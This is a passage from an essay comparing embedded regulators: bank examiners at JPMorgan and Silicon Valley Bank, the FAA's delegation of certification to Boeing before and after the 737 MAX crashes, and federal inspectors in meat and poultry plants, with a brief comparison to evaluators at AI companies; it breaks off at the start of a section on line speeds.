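Supervisors sum up their work in ratings from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). A bank's rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Holding companies have a separate system, which the Fed replaced for the largest ones in 2019.

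Between reviews, a team that finds a problem usually sends the firm's board a written notice called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which sets a timeframe for fixing it. The urgent version is a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Eisenbach and colleagues counted, to the nearest ten, the notices that the largest firms in the New York district received between January 2011 and November 2014.

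| Action | What it asks of the firm | Number | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRA | Fix a problem within a reasonable time | 1,340 | No |
| MRIA | Start fixing an urgent or repeated problem now | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or "4(m)" agreement | Accept terms that often restrict the firm until it improves | 20 | No |
| Formal order or written agreement | Comply, or face fines and limits on its business | 20 | Mostly |

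Only about one action in eighty was of a kind the public would normally hear about. Firms took an average of 1.4 years to resolve matters requiring attention (MRAs), and the MRAs still unresolved had been open for an average of 1.7 years.

An examiner cannot halt a bank's business on the spot, but under 12 USC 1818 the examiner's agency can remove a bank's officers, fine the bank, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop an unsafe practice. The OCC can also close a national bank. The agencies seldom have to go that far, because large banks regularly need their approval, and a poor rating can block a merger or new branches. In 2018 the Fed went further and barred Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The cap lasted until June 2025.

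Supervisors have a good reason to apply this pressure privately. A bank can fail because its depositors think it will, so publishing a bad rating might cause the failure it was meant to prevent. Managers also admit mistakes more easily in private, and a team can issue an MRA without the legal work that a formal order involves. However, outsiders cannot tell whether 1,340 MRAs reflect vigilance or routine paperwork. The next two cases became public only because the losses were too large to hide.

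### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested around $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In early 2012 one of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on them.

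*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on internal records from the bank and the OCC. The derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012 (the net amounts the contracts covered, which are much larger than the money at risk). The OCC's examiners at the bank knew almost nothing about it. The bank's routine reports on the investment office gave totals only for the whole office, not for the portfolio.

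The examiners received some warnings. In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank told the OCC about the breach and said a new model would soon lower the estimate. The new model halved it, from $132 million to $66 million, even as the traders kept adding to their positions, and no one at the OCC asked why. Between January and April the portfolio breached its risk limits more than 330 times. During the same months, the OCC did not notice that some of the investment office's regular reports had stopped arriving.

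When the press reported the trades in April, the OCC questioned the bank and at first accepted its assurances that there was little to worry about. The Senate investigators concluded that the bank had dodged oversight by leaving the portfolio out of its reports and answering requests with unhelpful totals, and that the OCC had tolerated this.

Part of the problem was examiners' reluctance to confront the bank. In late 2010 the OCC criticized JPMorgan Chase's investment office for lacking a documented method and clear records of its decisions. Ina Drew, who ran the office, spent 45 minutes on the phone disputing this with a senior examiner. In August 2011 the bank temporarily stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss reports for its investment bank, on the orders of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Examiners who meet this kind of resistance over ordinary requests may stop pressing some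 of them.

The Fed had come closer to finding the problem. Its inspector general concluded in 2014 that the New York Fed's team had recognized the risks of the investment office's trading years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did so or told the OCC about its concerns. The team then lost much of what it knew about the office through staff turnover during the 2011 reorganization, which was meant to deepen knowledge of each firm.

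As at Davis-Besse, the inspectors were in the building and did not follow up on the warning signs they had. But a large bank makes this mistake easier, because resident examiners are present in only part of it. About 65 people were covering an institution with roughly a quarter of a million employees, and according to a May 2012 New York Times report, none of the regulators sat in the investment office.

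In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four regulators, including the OCC and the Fed. US prosecutors charged two former JPMorgan employees with hiding losses, but not with obstructing an examination, and dropped the case in 2017.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it together with the state. Technology companies kept their cash there, and deposits grew rapidly during the boom of 2020 and 2021. The bank's parent grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion in two years. The bank invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. On the morning of March 10, they asked for about $100 billion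 more, and the state closed the bank that day.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure and published it seven weeks later, along with supervisory letters and ratings that are normally confidential.

The findings had led to little action. In late 2021 examiners identified basic weaknesses in how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, yet they kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. In May 2022 they issued three MRIAs on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. That August they lowered the bank's management rating and started work on a memorandum of understanding, but they had still not delivered it seven months later. Examiners had noticed flaws in how the bank measured interest rate risk in 2020,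 2021 and 2022 but issued no finding. In November 2022 they told the bank they would issue one, but the bank failed before they did.

The bank's growth had also moved it between two supervisory programs. Firms with under $100 billion in assets got a small team and lighter standards. The bank had already outgrown that arrangement when a larger team with stricter standards took over in 2021. Staff told Barr's reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The reviewers concluded that supervisors had failed to see how vulnerable the bank was and, where they did see vulnerabilities, had failed to make the bank act quickly enough.

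Bankers interpret the record differently, according to Zawya's *Wall Street banks push Fed to future-proof supervision overhaul, sources say*. They point out that most of the bank's 19 open MRAs (the count of 31 includes more urgent findings) did not concern the problems that brought it down. In this view, the examiners raised so many minor complaints that they distracted the bank's managers.

Both readings have some merit. A team that issues dozens of findings and rates interest rate risk satisfactory has its priorities wrong. But the examiners did spot the flaw in the bank's interest rate models three years in a row, and they were not ready to report it in a form the bank could not ignore. Issuing fewer findings might have helped them set priorities, but it probably would not have made them more willing to confront the bank. The three MRIAs of May 2022 also count against the bankers' case,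 because they concerned governance, which critics regard as a distraction, and the bank's governance was bad.

### What happens when examiners leave

Famous bank failures are poor evidence of how well supervision works, because the losses that examiners prevent go unreported. Economists have therefore looked for cases where examiners' attention changed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, studies a sudden drop in supervision of savings and loans, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983 the thrift regulator moved the office covering Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory employees went along, and examinations fell by about a third over the next two years. The rules stayed the same,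 and thrifts elsewhere kept their examiners. Comparing the two groups before and after the move, the paper finds that the affected thrifts grew faster, shifted into riskier real estate, and failed more often.

The region's economy rose and crashed with the oil price in the same decade, so oil may explain some of the study's findings. A study of a single region cannot fully rule that out, even with careful comparisons.

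Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela avoided the problem by studying many small events, the closures of OCC field offices over the years, instead of a single large one. When an office closed, other OCC offices, often farther away, took over its banks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021) compares these banks with similar ones in the same places at the same times. After a closure, the affected banks paid more cash to their shareholders, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. This is also evidence about capture, because if nearby examiners had mostly gone easy on a bank, replacing them with strangers should have made the bank more cautious, and the opposite happened.

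A third study, by three of Eisenbach's co-authors, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compared banks that received different amounts of attention. Reserve Banks spend extra hours on the biggest banks in their own district, so a mid-sized bank may get much more attention in one district than in another where it ranks lower. The banks with more attention had safer loans and steadier earnings, without slower growth or lower profits.

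Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that examiners restrain risk, and some evidence that having them nearby helps. They are weaker evidence about the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank, because most of the institutions were far smaller than JPMorgan, and the two relocation studies measured the loss of experienced staff or the distance to an office.

### Cuts and narrower findings since 2025

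Michelle Bowman, a former banker whom President Trump made the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, plans to cut the Fed's supervision and regulation division by 30 percent, from 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. She hopes to do this mainly through attrition and voluntary departures, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. Barr, who is still a governor, argues that the cut will make supervisors slower to respond to risks and that the Fed took nearly a decade to build its capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

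The cut applies to the division in Washington. It does not cover staff of the regional Reserve Banks, who do most of the examining, but they have noticed the change in direction. Some examiners have taken Bowman's policies to mean that they should not be tough on banks. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several people who said supervisors had sidelined examiners after banks complained to her. Bowman says she wants examiners to stop dwelling on "procedural and documentation shortcomings" and to look at a bank's main financial risks. The accounts of sidelined examiners are anonymous, which is hard to avoid because supervision is confidential by law.

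By September 2025 the OCC and the Fed had postponed, reduced or canceled some bank examinations, mostly on subjects like climate and reputational risk, according to Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025). In some cases they did so because layoffs and a hiring freeze had left too few examiners.

The change to findings probably matters more. In October 2025 the Fed decided to reserve MRAs for material financial risks and to raise other concerns as nonbinding "observations". The Fed had dropped observations in 2013 because the financial crisis had shown that lenders mostly ignored them, according to two former officials cited in the Zawya article. A February 2026 memo also allowed supervisors to downgrade some existing MRAs. Banks now want a written promise that an observation will not become an MRA unless the facts change.

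The OCC and the FDIC went further and put their standard into a regulation, which takes effect on November 2, 2026. Under the rule, an "unsafe or unsound practice" must depart from prudent banking and must also be likely to materially harm the bank's finances, threaten a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, or have already done material harm. Weak policies, processes or paperwork are not enough on their own, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026). The agencies also tightened the test for MRAs. Examiners still have some discretion at the biggest banks, because the threshold for material harm falls as a bank's risks rise and examiners there can look at a single business line or product, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026).

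The regulation should focus examiners on matters like Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. It would also have made it harder for the OCC to raise its 2010 complaint about JPMorgan's investment office, because the complaint was about missing records at a profitable office.

The agencies have also changed the ratings. In November 2025 the Fed eased the test for counting a large holding company as "well managed", so that a serious weakness in one of three areas no longer disqualifies it. In 2026 the agencies jointly proposed reworking CAMELS. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell 2026) argues that, together with the other changes, this fundamentally alters how banks and supervisors deal with each other.

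The OCC's previous leadership merged large-bank supervision with the rest in 2025, but Gould restored a separate group from October 1 of that year for banks that have over $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). On September 28, 2026, he said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026). If the limit covers the largest banks, where examiners have worked all year, it will end the resident arrangement there, much as the New York Fed ended its own a decade ago. Gould wants to narrow supervision, whereas the New York Fed wanted its examiners to be more independent.

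Computer security concerns are a reason for examiners to review sensitive documents on site. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading some of its officials' emails, and several large banks, including JPMorgan, restricted what they sent the agency electronically. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC announced that examiners may read a bank's most sensitive documents on its premises instead of copying them to government systems. They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering that a breach might have exposed its confidential information (*Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026).

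## Aviation designees and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new American airliners are safe to fly, but the manufacturers' own employees, the designees described earlier, do most of the checking. They work with a design every day, and nuclear and bank regulators try to get similar contact by placing their own staff inside firms. The manufacturer also pays the designees' salaries, whereas the private evaluators at AI companies work for outside organizations.

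Boeing had about 1,500 such designees when the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two nearly new MAXs later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

### Who selects the designees and who pays them

*Issuance of certificates*, 49 USC 44702(d), lets the head of the FAA delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. The agency can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason, and it can reverse a designee's decision. It also keeps leverage over manufacturers, because they cannot sell an airliner without FAA certificates.

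The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as designees, and each dealt regularly with a specialist at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates to a whole company and took full effect four years later. Under subpart D of 14 CFR part 183, reproduced in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), the company sets up an "ODA unit" of employees who act for the FAA. The unit may do only what its procedures manual allows, and the FAA must approve the manual first.

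Until 2022 Boeing selected the members of its unit with minimal FAA involvement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing also pays and supervises the members. The law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains that they still answer to the FAA when they act on the agency's behalf.

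Part 183 tries to protect that second loyalty. The company must give unit members enough authority to do the job and prevent conflicting duties or interference from affecting their work. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities, records and products connected with the delegated work "at any time and for any reason". The company must also tell the FAA about any condition that could make a certified product unsafe. This candor duty is narrower than the NRC's because it covers only products the unit has already approved.

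### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) proposed a system that would give companies more approval functions, make those functions uniform and let more companies take part. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress in 2019 that designees handle low-risk and well-understood designs so that FAA engineers can concentrate on new or safety-critical ones.

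The FAA would struggle to manage without designees. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA's Boeing office had 42 or 45 people, depending on the count, to oversee about 1,500 designees. Only 23 or 24 of the staff were engineers, so there were more than 60 designees per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. Two technical staff covered each Boeing airplane program, and some were new to the work.

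In 2015, well before the crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no thorough way to decide how many people it needed to oversee ODAs, and that the problems it found at them were often paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design.

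### From design data to a certificate

Suppose Boeing redesigns a fitting that holds a wing flap. In simplified form, the approval goes like this:

1. Boeing applies to change the airplane's type certificate, which approves the design. It settles with the FAA which safety rules apply. Parts of an older airplane that the change does not affect can often stay under older rules.
2. Boeing writes a certification plan, which explains how it will demonstrate that the fitting meets each rule, for example with a strength calculation and a load test. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
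3. Boeing's engineers produce the drawings, calculations and test results.
4. A unit member with the right expertise reviews the data on the FAA's behalf. If the fitting meets the rules, the member signs a finding of compliance.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, giving more attention to riskier items, makes the findings it kept for itself, and issues the certificate if it agrees.

The factory then needs a production certificate, which the unit cannot issue. But the unit can determine that a finished airplane matches the approved design and is safe to operate, and the FAA can let it issue that airplane's airworthiness certificate.

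The weak point is how the FAA decides what to delegate. The agency should review anything new or dangerous itself, but it learns what is new or dangerous mostly from the company. A manufacturer that describes a novel system as a small addition to an old one makes the system look routine.

### MCAS

Boeing's 737 dates from 1967. The MAX version had larger engines than the previous one, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down without any command from the pilot.

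Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit on stabilizer movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

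Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A unit member concurred. (Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, which suggests a less deliberate attempt to hide it.)

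The FAA delegated more of the MAX certification work to Boeing over time. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but it later delegated that review too.

The House committee's staff compared what people at Boeing knew with what they told the FAA:

| Year | What people at Boeing knew | What the FAA learned |
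|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic" | Four unit members knew of this. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Employees planned to present MCAS as part of speed trim | The committee found no evidence that the unit member who concurred told the FAA |
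| 2015–2016 | Unit members questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor and pilots' ability to handle repeated activations | The concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data did not reach the FAA |
| 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials agreed to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. They learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
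| 2017–2018 | An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs | A unit member knew and did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds, so the simulator result contradicted an assumption the certification depended on. But the committee's staff conceded that Boeing was not obliged to disclose the result, and that some of the unit members' omissions broke no rule. A unit member could therefore follow the procedures manual exactly and still not tell the FAA about a serious danger.

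### Two explanations for the failure

After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions. The panel concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed, and it spread the information across so many documents that the system was hard to assess as a whole. The FAA board that evaluates pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did.

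The panel accepted delegation in principle, noting that most aviation authorities delegate and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. It objected to how the FAA carried it out, with too few experienced engineers and with procedures that kept unit members from talking freely to the agency. A separate committee appointed by the Transportation Department recommended keeping the delegation system.

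The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in their report, blaming regulatory capture and conflicts of interest built into the ODA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much to industry, but only a quarter of the staff replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

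American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a remarkable record that defenders of delegation could cite. But most of the airplanes in service then had been designed under the older system of individual designees.

The record on MCAS supports the panel's emphasis on communication. Boeing's unit members were competent enough to find the two weaknesses that mattered most, the system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations, but the Boeing colleagues they told did not resolve them. Under the older system, a designee would have had a regular contact at the FAA. The ODA put Boeing managers between the two, partly to spare FAA specialists from many inquiries. Pressure also matters, because an engineer who fears for their career has more reason to leave a concern with those managers. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle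 Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept the ODA and changed the relationship between unit members, their managers and the FAA.

| | Individual designees | ODA before the act | ODA after the act |
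|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | FAA | Company | Company proposes, FAA approves |
| Who pays them | Employer or client | Company | Company |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular contact with one specialist | Mostly through company managers | FAA adviser assigned to them |
| Penalty for a supervisor who interferes | None specific to designees | None specific to designees | Civil penalty |

Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft has needed the FAA's approval to add anyone to its unit of FAA designees. Under 49 USC 44741, the agency has 30 days to approve or reject a candidate and can later revoke its approval for any reason. The act also required the FAA to check the qualifications of existing unit members at makers of large airliners. Congress authorized $3 million a year for this work, which is not much for units the size of Boeing's.

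The next section, 44742, makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airplanes to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Part 183 had required companies to prevent interference since 2005, but under the new law the supervisor can personally be fined. Members report interference to an office in the company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA.

The act also gives the unit members who make compliance findings an FAA adviser with suitable expertise, and requires the agency to audit each ODA at least every seven years, according to the statute as reprinted by CustomsMobile. Unless the matter is routine, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the compliance findings or safety review for any feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This rule would have applied to MCAS and the four-second assumption,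 but only if someone had told the FAA what MCAS could do.

An expert panel required by the act examined Boeing and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganized its unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against members, but that they could still do so, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions. The act had given the FAA a say in who joins the unit but not in what members earn, so it left open who should pay an assessor.

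### Inspectors on the factory floor

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so a crew could repair some rivets and had made no record of removing it.

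Unlike MCAS, which was a design failure, this was a production failure, and it exposed a different limit of the FAA's methods. The agency oversaw Boeing's factories mostly by auditing the company's quality system and paperwork. An auditor would have had trouble finding this mistake because there was no document to audit. Someone on the factory floor at the right moment might have seen it, but that would have taken luck, since a factory that size has thousands of jobs under way at once.

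The FAA responded with two measures that resemble those of a resident regulator. Later that month it capped Boeing's production at 38 MAXs a month. It also stationed more inspectors at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the MAX's fuselage, to watch the work and talk to mechanics, and planned to raise their number from 24 to 55. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA stationed the inspectors under its general right to inspect manufacturers, so it could move them elsewhere without changing a rule, as the OCC can with its bank examiners.

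The cap was a strong form of stop power because Boeing earns most of an airplane's price on delivery. The FAA had also issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, and every new 787 since 2022, itself instead of through Boeing's unit, so an FAA inspector had to approve each of these airplanes before Boeing could deliver it.

The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for not acting effectively on Boeing's repeated problems with records of removed parts. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, starting that month.

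On September 12, 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the airplane did not comply. This happened after the ban on interference took effect, which is evidence that the pressure had continued and that the FAA could now learn of such a case and punish it.

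Two weeks later the FAA gave Boeing back part of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing's unit and the FAA issued them for MAXs and 787s in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the assembly line, where they could catch defects earlier. That is a reasonable use of scarce inspectors, but it depends on Boeing's unit members resisting pressure to sign in the weeks when no FAA inspector makes the final check. In October the agency raised the MAX production limit to 42 airplanes a month.

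Boeing's authorization therefore continues through 2026 and, unless the FAA ends it early, into 2028. The eCFR text of Part 183 in force in July 2026 lists no amendment to the ODA rules since 2011, so the new protections for unit members come from the 2020 act.

### The fraud case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The case concerned how much training pilots would need, a decision that the FAA had never delegated and that its own Aircraft Evaluation Group made. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. In November 2016 they learned that MCAS could operate at low speeds, and they did not correct what the group had been told. The group's report on the MAX then left out MCAS, and so did the manuals and training materials for American pilots. Government specialists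 had therefore made the decision on false information, much as the NRC had when it let Davis-Besse keep running.

Like FirstEnergy, Boeing received a deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. Prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance program. They also charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. No one was convicted over MCAS, whereas juries convicted two of the three men tried over Davis-Besse.

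The three-year agreement was due to end on January 7, 2024, two days after the door plug blew out. In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken it by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent compliance monitor for three years. In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to its diversity requirement for choosing the monitor and to the small role it left for the court.

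In May 2025, under the Trump administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid the additional penalty, put another $444.5 million into a fund for the families and spent $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing would hire its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Many of the families objected and wanted a trial. O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but that he had no legal basis for refusing the government's request. Lawyers for the families said they would appeal.

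## Continuous federal inspection in meat and poultry plants

American slaughterhouses have worked for more than a century under a restriction much like the FAA's plane-by-plane approval of new 737 MAXs. A plant may not slaughter unless a government inspector is present, and nobody may sell the meat without the government's mark. There are narrow exceptions, such as butchering a farmer's animal for the farmer's own use.

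Most of these inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In some plants a state employs them and USDA supervises.

### The law

Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act in 1906, just after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* made Chicago's packinghouses notorious. Under the Act, now part of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, inspectors examine animals before they enter the plant (section 603) and every carcass and its parts after slaughter (section 604). They mark sound meat "inspected and passed" and condemn the rest, which the plant must destroy in front of an inspector. If the plant refuses, USDA can withdraw its inspectors.

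Section 605 applies the same treatment to carcasses a plant buys from elsewhere. Section 606 covers products such as sausage and ham and gives inspectors access to every part of the plant by day or night, whether or not it is running. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 has similar rules for birds. Its section 455(b) requires a post-mortem inspection of "each bird processed".

A slaughter line has to stop when its inspectors leave, unlike the reactor at Clinton, which keeps running after its resident inspectors go home. The government must therefore supply inspectors for every line on every shift. In 2013, when automatic budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home without pay, plants across the country faced closing for days, and Congress quickly found money to keep the inspectors at work. The requirement also burdens small farmers. Southeast AgNET's *Examples of USDA Efforts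 in Support of Presidential Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Mindy Brashears, USDA's under secretary for food safety, described waits of up to a year for a place at a small inspected plant in some remote areas. Other farmers drive five hours to reach one.

### What the plant owes, and what inspectors can stop

A company gets its inspectors by applying for a legal authorization called a grant of inspection. Before FSIS issues one, the company must write sanitation procedures and a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plan, which identifies where its process could make food unsafe and how it will control each point. A new plant gets a conditional grant of up to 90 days, during which it must show that the plan works.

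The plant must give inspectors a furnished, rent-free office with heat, light, lockers and cleaning, and it must launder their work clothes. The government pays for inspection during the plant's approved regular hours, and the plant reimburses it for inspection during overtime and on holidays. The plant must keep records and show them to inspectors. If it has reason to believe that unsafe meat has left the building, it must tell FSIS within 24 hours.

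Under Section 622, anyone who pays an inspector to influence a decision faces one to three years in prison. An inspector who accepts a gift from a meat company, whatever the giver's motive, faces the same term and loses the job. FSIS also rotates inspectors among assignments.

Inspectors can do more on the spot than any of the officials described so far. An inspector who finds a dirty slicer can attach a "U.S. Rejected" tag to it, and the plant may not use the machine until a government inspector removes the tag. Inspectors can also tag a whole room, hold back suspect product, and slow or stop the line.

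More senior officials decide on stronger measures. FSIS can withhold the mark of inspection from some or all of a plant's products, or suspend inspection by withdrawing its staff from all or part of the plant. It can suspend inspection without warning if unsanitary conditions would make the food unsafe or if somebody threatens an inspector. For repeated violations, it normally notifies the plant first and lets it respond. Inhumane slaughter is also grounds for suspension, according to the summary of section 603 in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, Food and Drugs*. Permanently withdrawing inspection requires a formal proceeding.

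A federal appeals court limited these powers in 2001. Supreme Beef, a Texas ground-beef plant, had repeatedly failed USDA's *Salmonella* tests, and the department had moved to pull out its inspectors. The court ruled against USDA because the bacteria may have arrived in the meat the plant bought, so failing the tests did not prove that the plant itself was unsanitary.

### Slaughter lines and processing rooms

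On a traditional slaughter line, inspectors stand at fixed points and check the head, internal organs and outside of each carcass by sight, touch and smell for tumors, parasites and other signs of disease. A traditional hog line can have up to seven inspectors.

Plants that only process meat, such as those that turn pork into hot dogs, get much less attention. An inspector visits at least once per shift, often on a round of several plants, to check sanitation, read records and watch some of the work, but does not examine each item. A processing plant needs the same grant and mark as a slaughterhouse, but production continues when the inspector leaves. These inspectors fit the definition of a resident regulator only loosely.

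### Who has to look at the carcass

Inspectors cannot see, feel or smell *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. By the 1990s FSIS regarded such bacteria as a more serious danger than the problems inspectors could detect. It also thought plants had little incentive to remove bad carcasses, since a government employee would do it for them. FSIS began a pilot project in which plant workers would sort good carcasses from bad while federal inspectors watched them and checked samples.

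The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued with some inspectors and a consumer group. The union had jobs to protect, but it argued that the law requires inspectors to inspect carcasses themselves. The government replied that an official who watches a plant worker examine a carcass has inspected it. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), Judge Randolph wrote that one might as well call umpires pitchers because they watch others throw. He concluded that under the pilot, federal employees would be "inspecting people not carcasses".

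In the revised pilot, FSIS returned its inspectors to the slaughter line. Plant workers still sorted and trimmed first, but federal inspectors at up to three fixed stations then examined the head, organs and carcass of every hog. The same court accepted this in *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002), but only as an experiment, and warned that it might decide differently on a permanent rule. AFGE said USDA had won this case but might still lose the larger dispute.

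FSIS issued the permanent rule for hogs in October 2019, creating the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System, which plants may choose to join. Plant workers remove dead and visibly sick animals before the federal inspectors look at the herd. After slaughter, they trim off contamination and mark diseased parts. Consumer groups argued that the system again handed the government's job to the company, but a federal judge in California upheld the rule in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*.

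Unlike Boeing's designees, the sorters do not act for the government, and a federal inspector still passes or condemns each carcass. But the company now controls what the inspector sees, much as a bank's staff select what its examiners read.

FSIS had decent evidence that the new system was no worse than the old one. In its report on the pilot, it compared five hog plants with 21 similar ones under traditional inspection. The pilot plants received more checks away from the line, complied better with sanitation rules and did at least as well on *Salmonella*. Five volunteer plants are a small sample, however, and in 2013 USDA's inspector general found that FSIS had not overseen the pilot adequately. In 2018 FSIS predicted that the new system would lead to 2,533 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses a year, but in the final rule it said only that there might be fewer.

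### How fast the line may run

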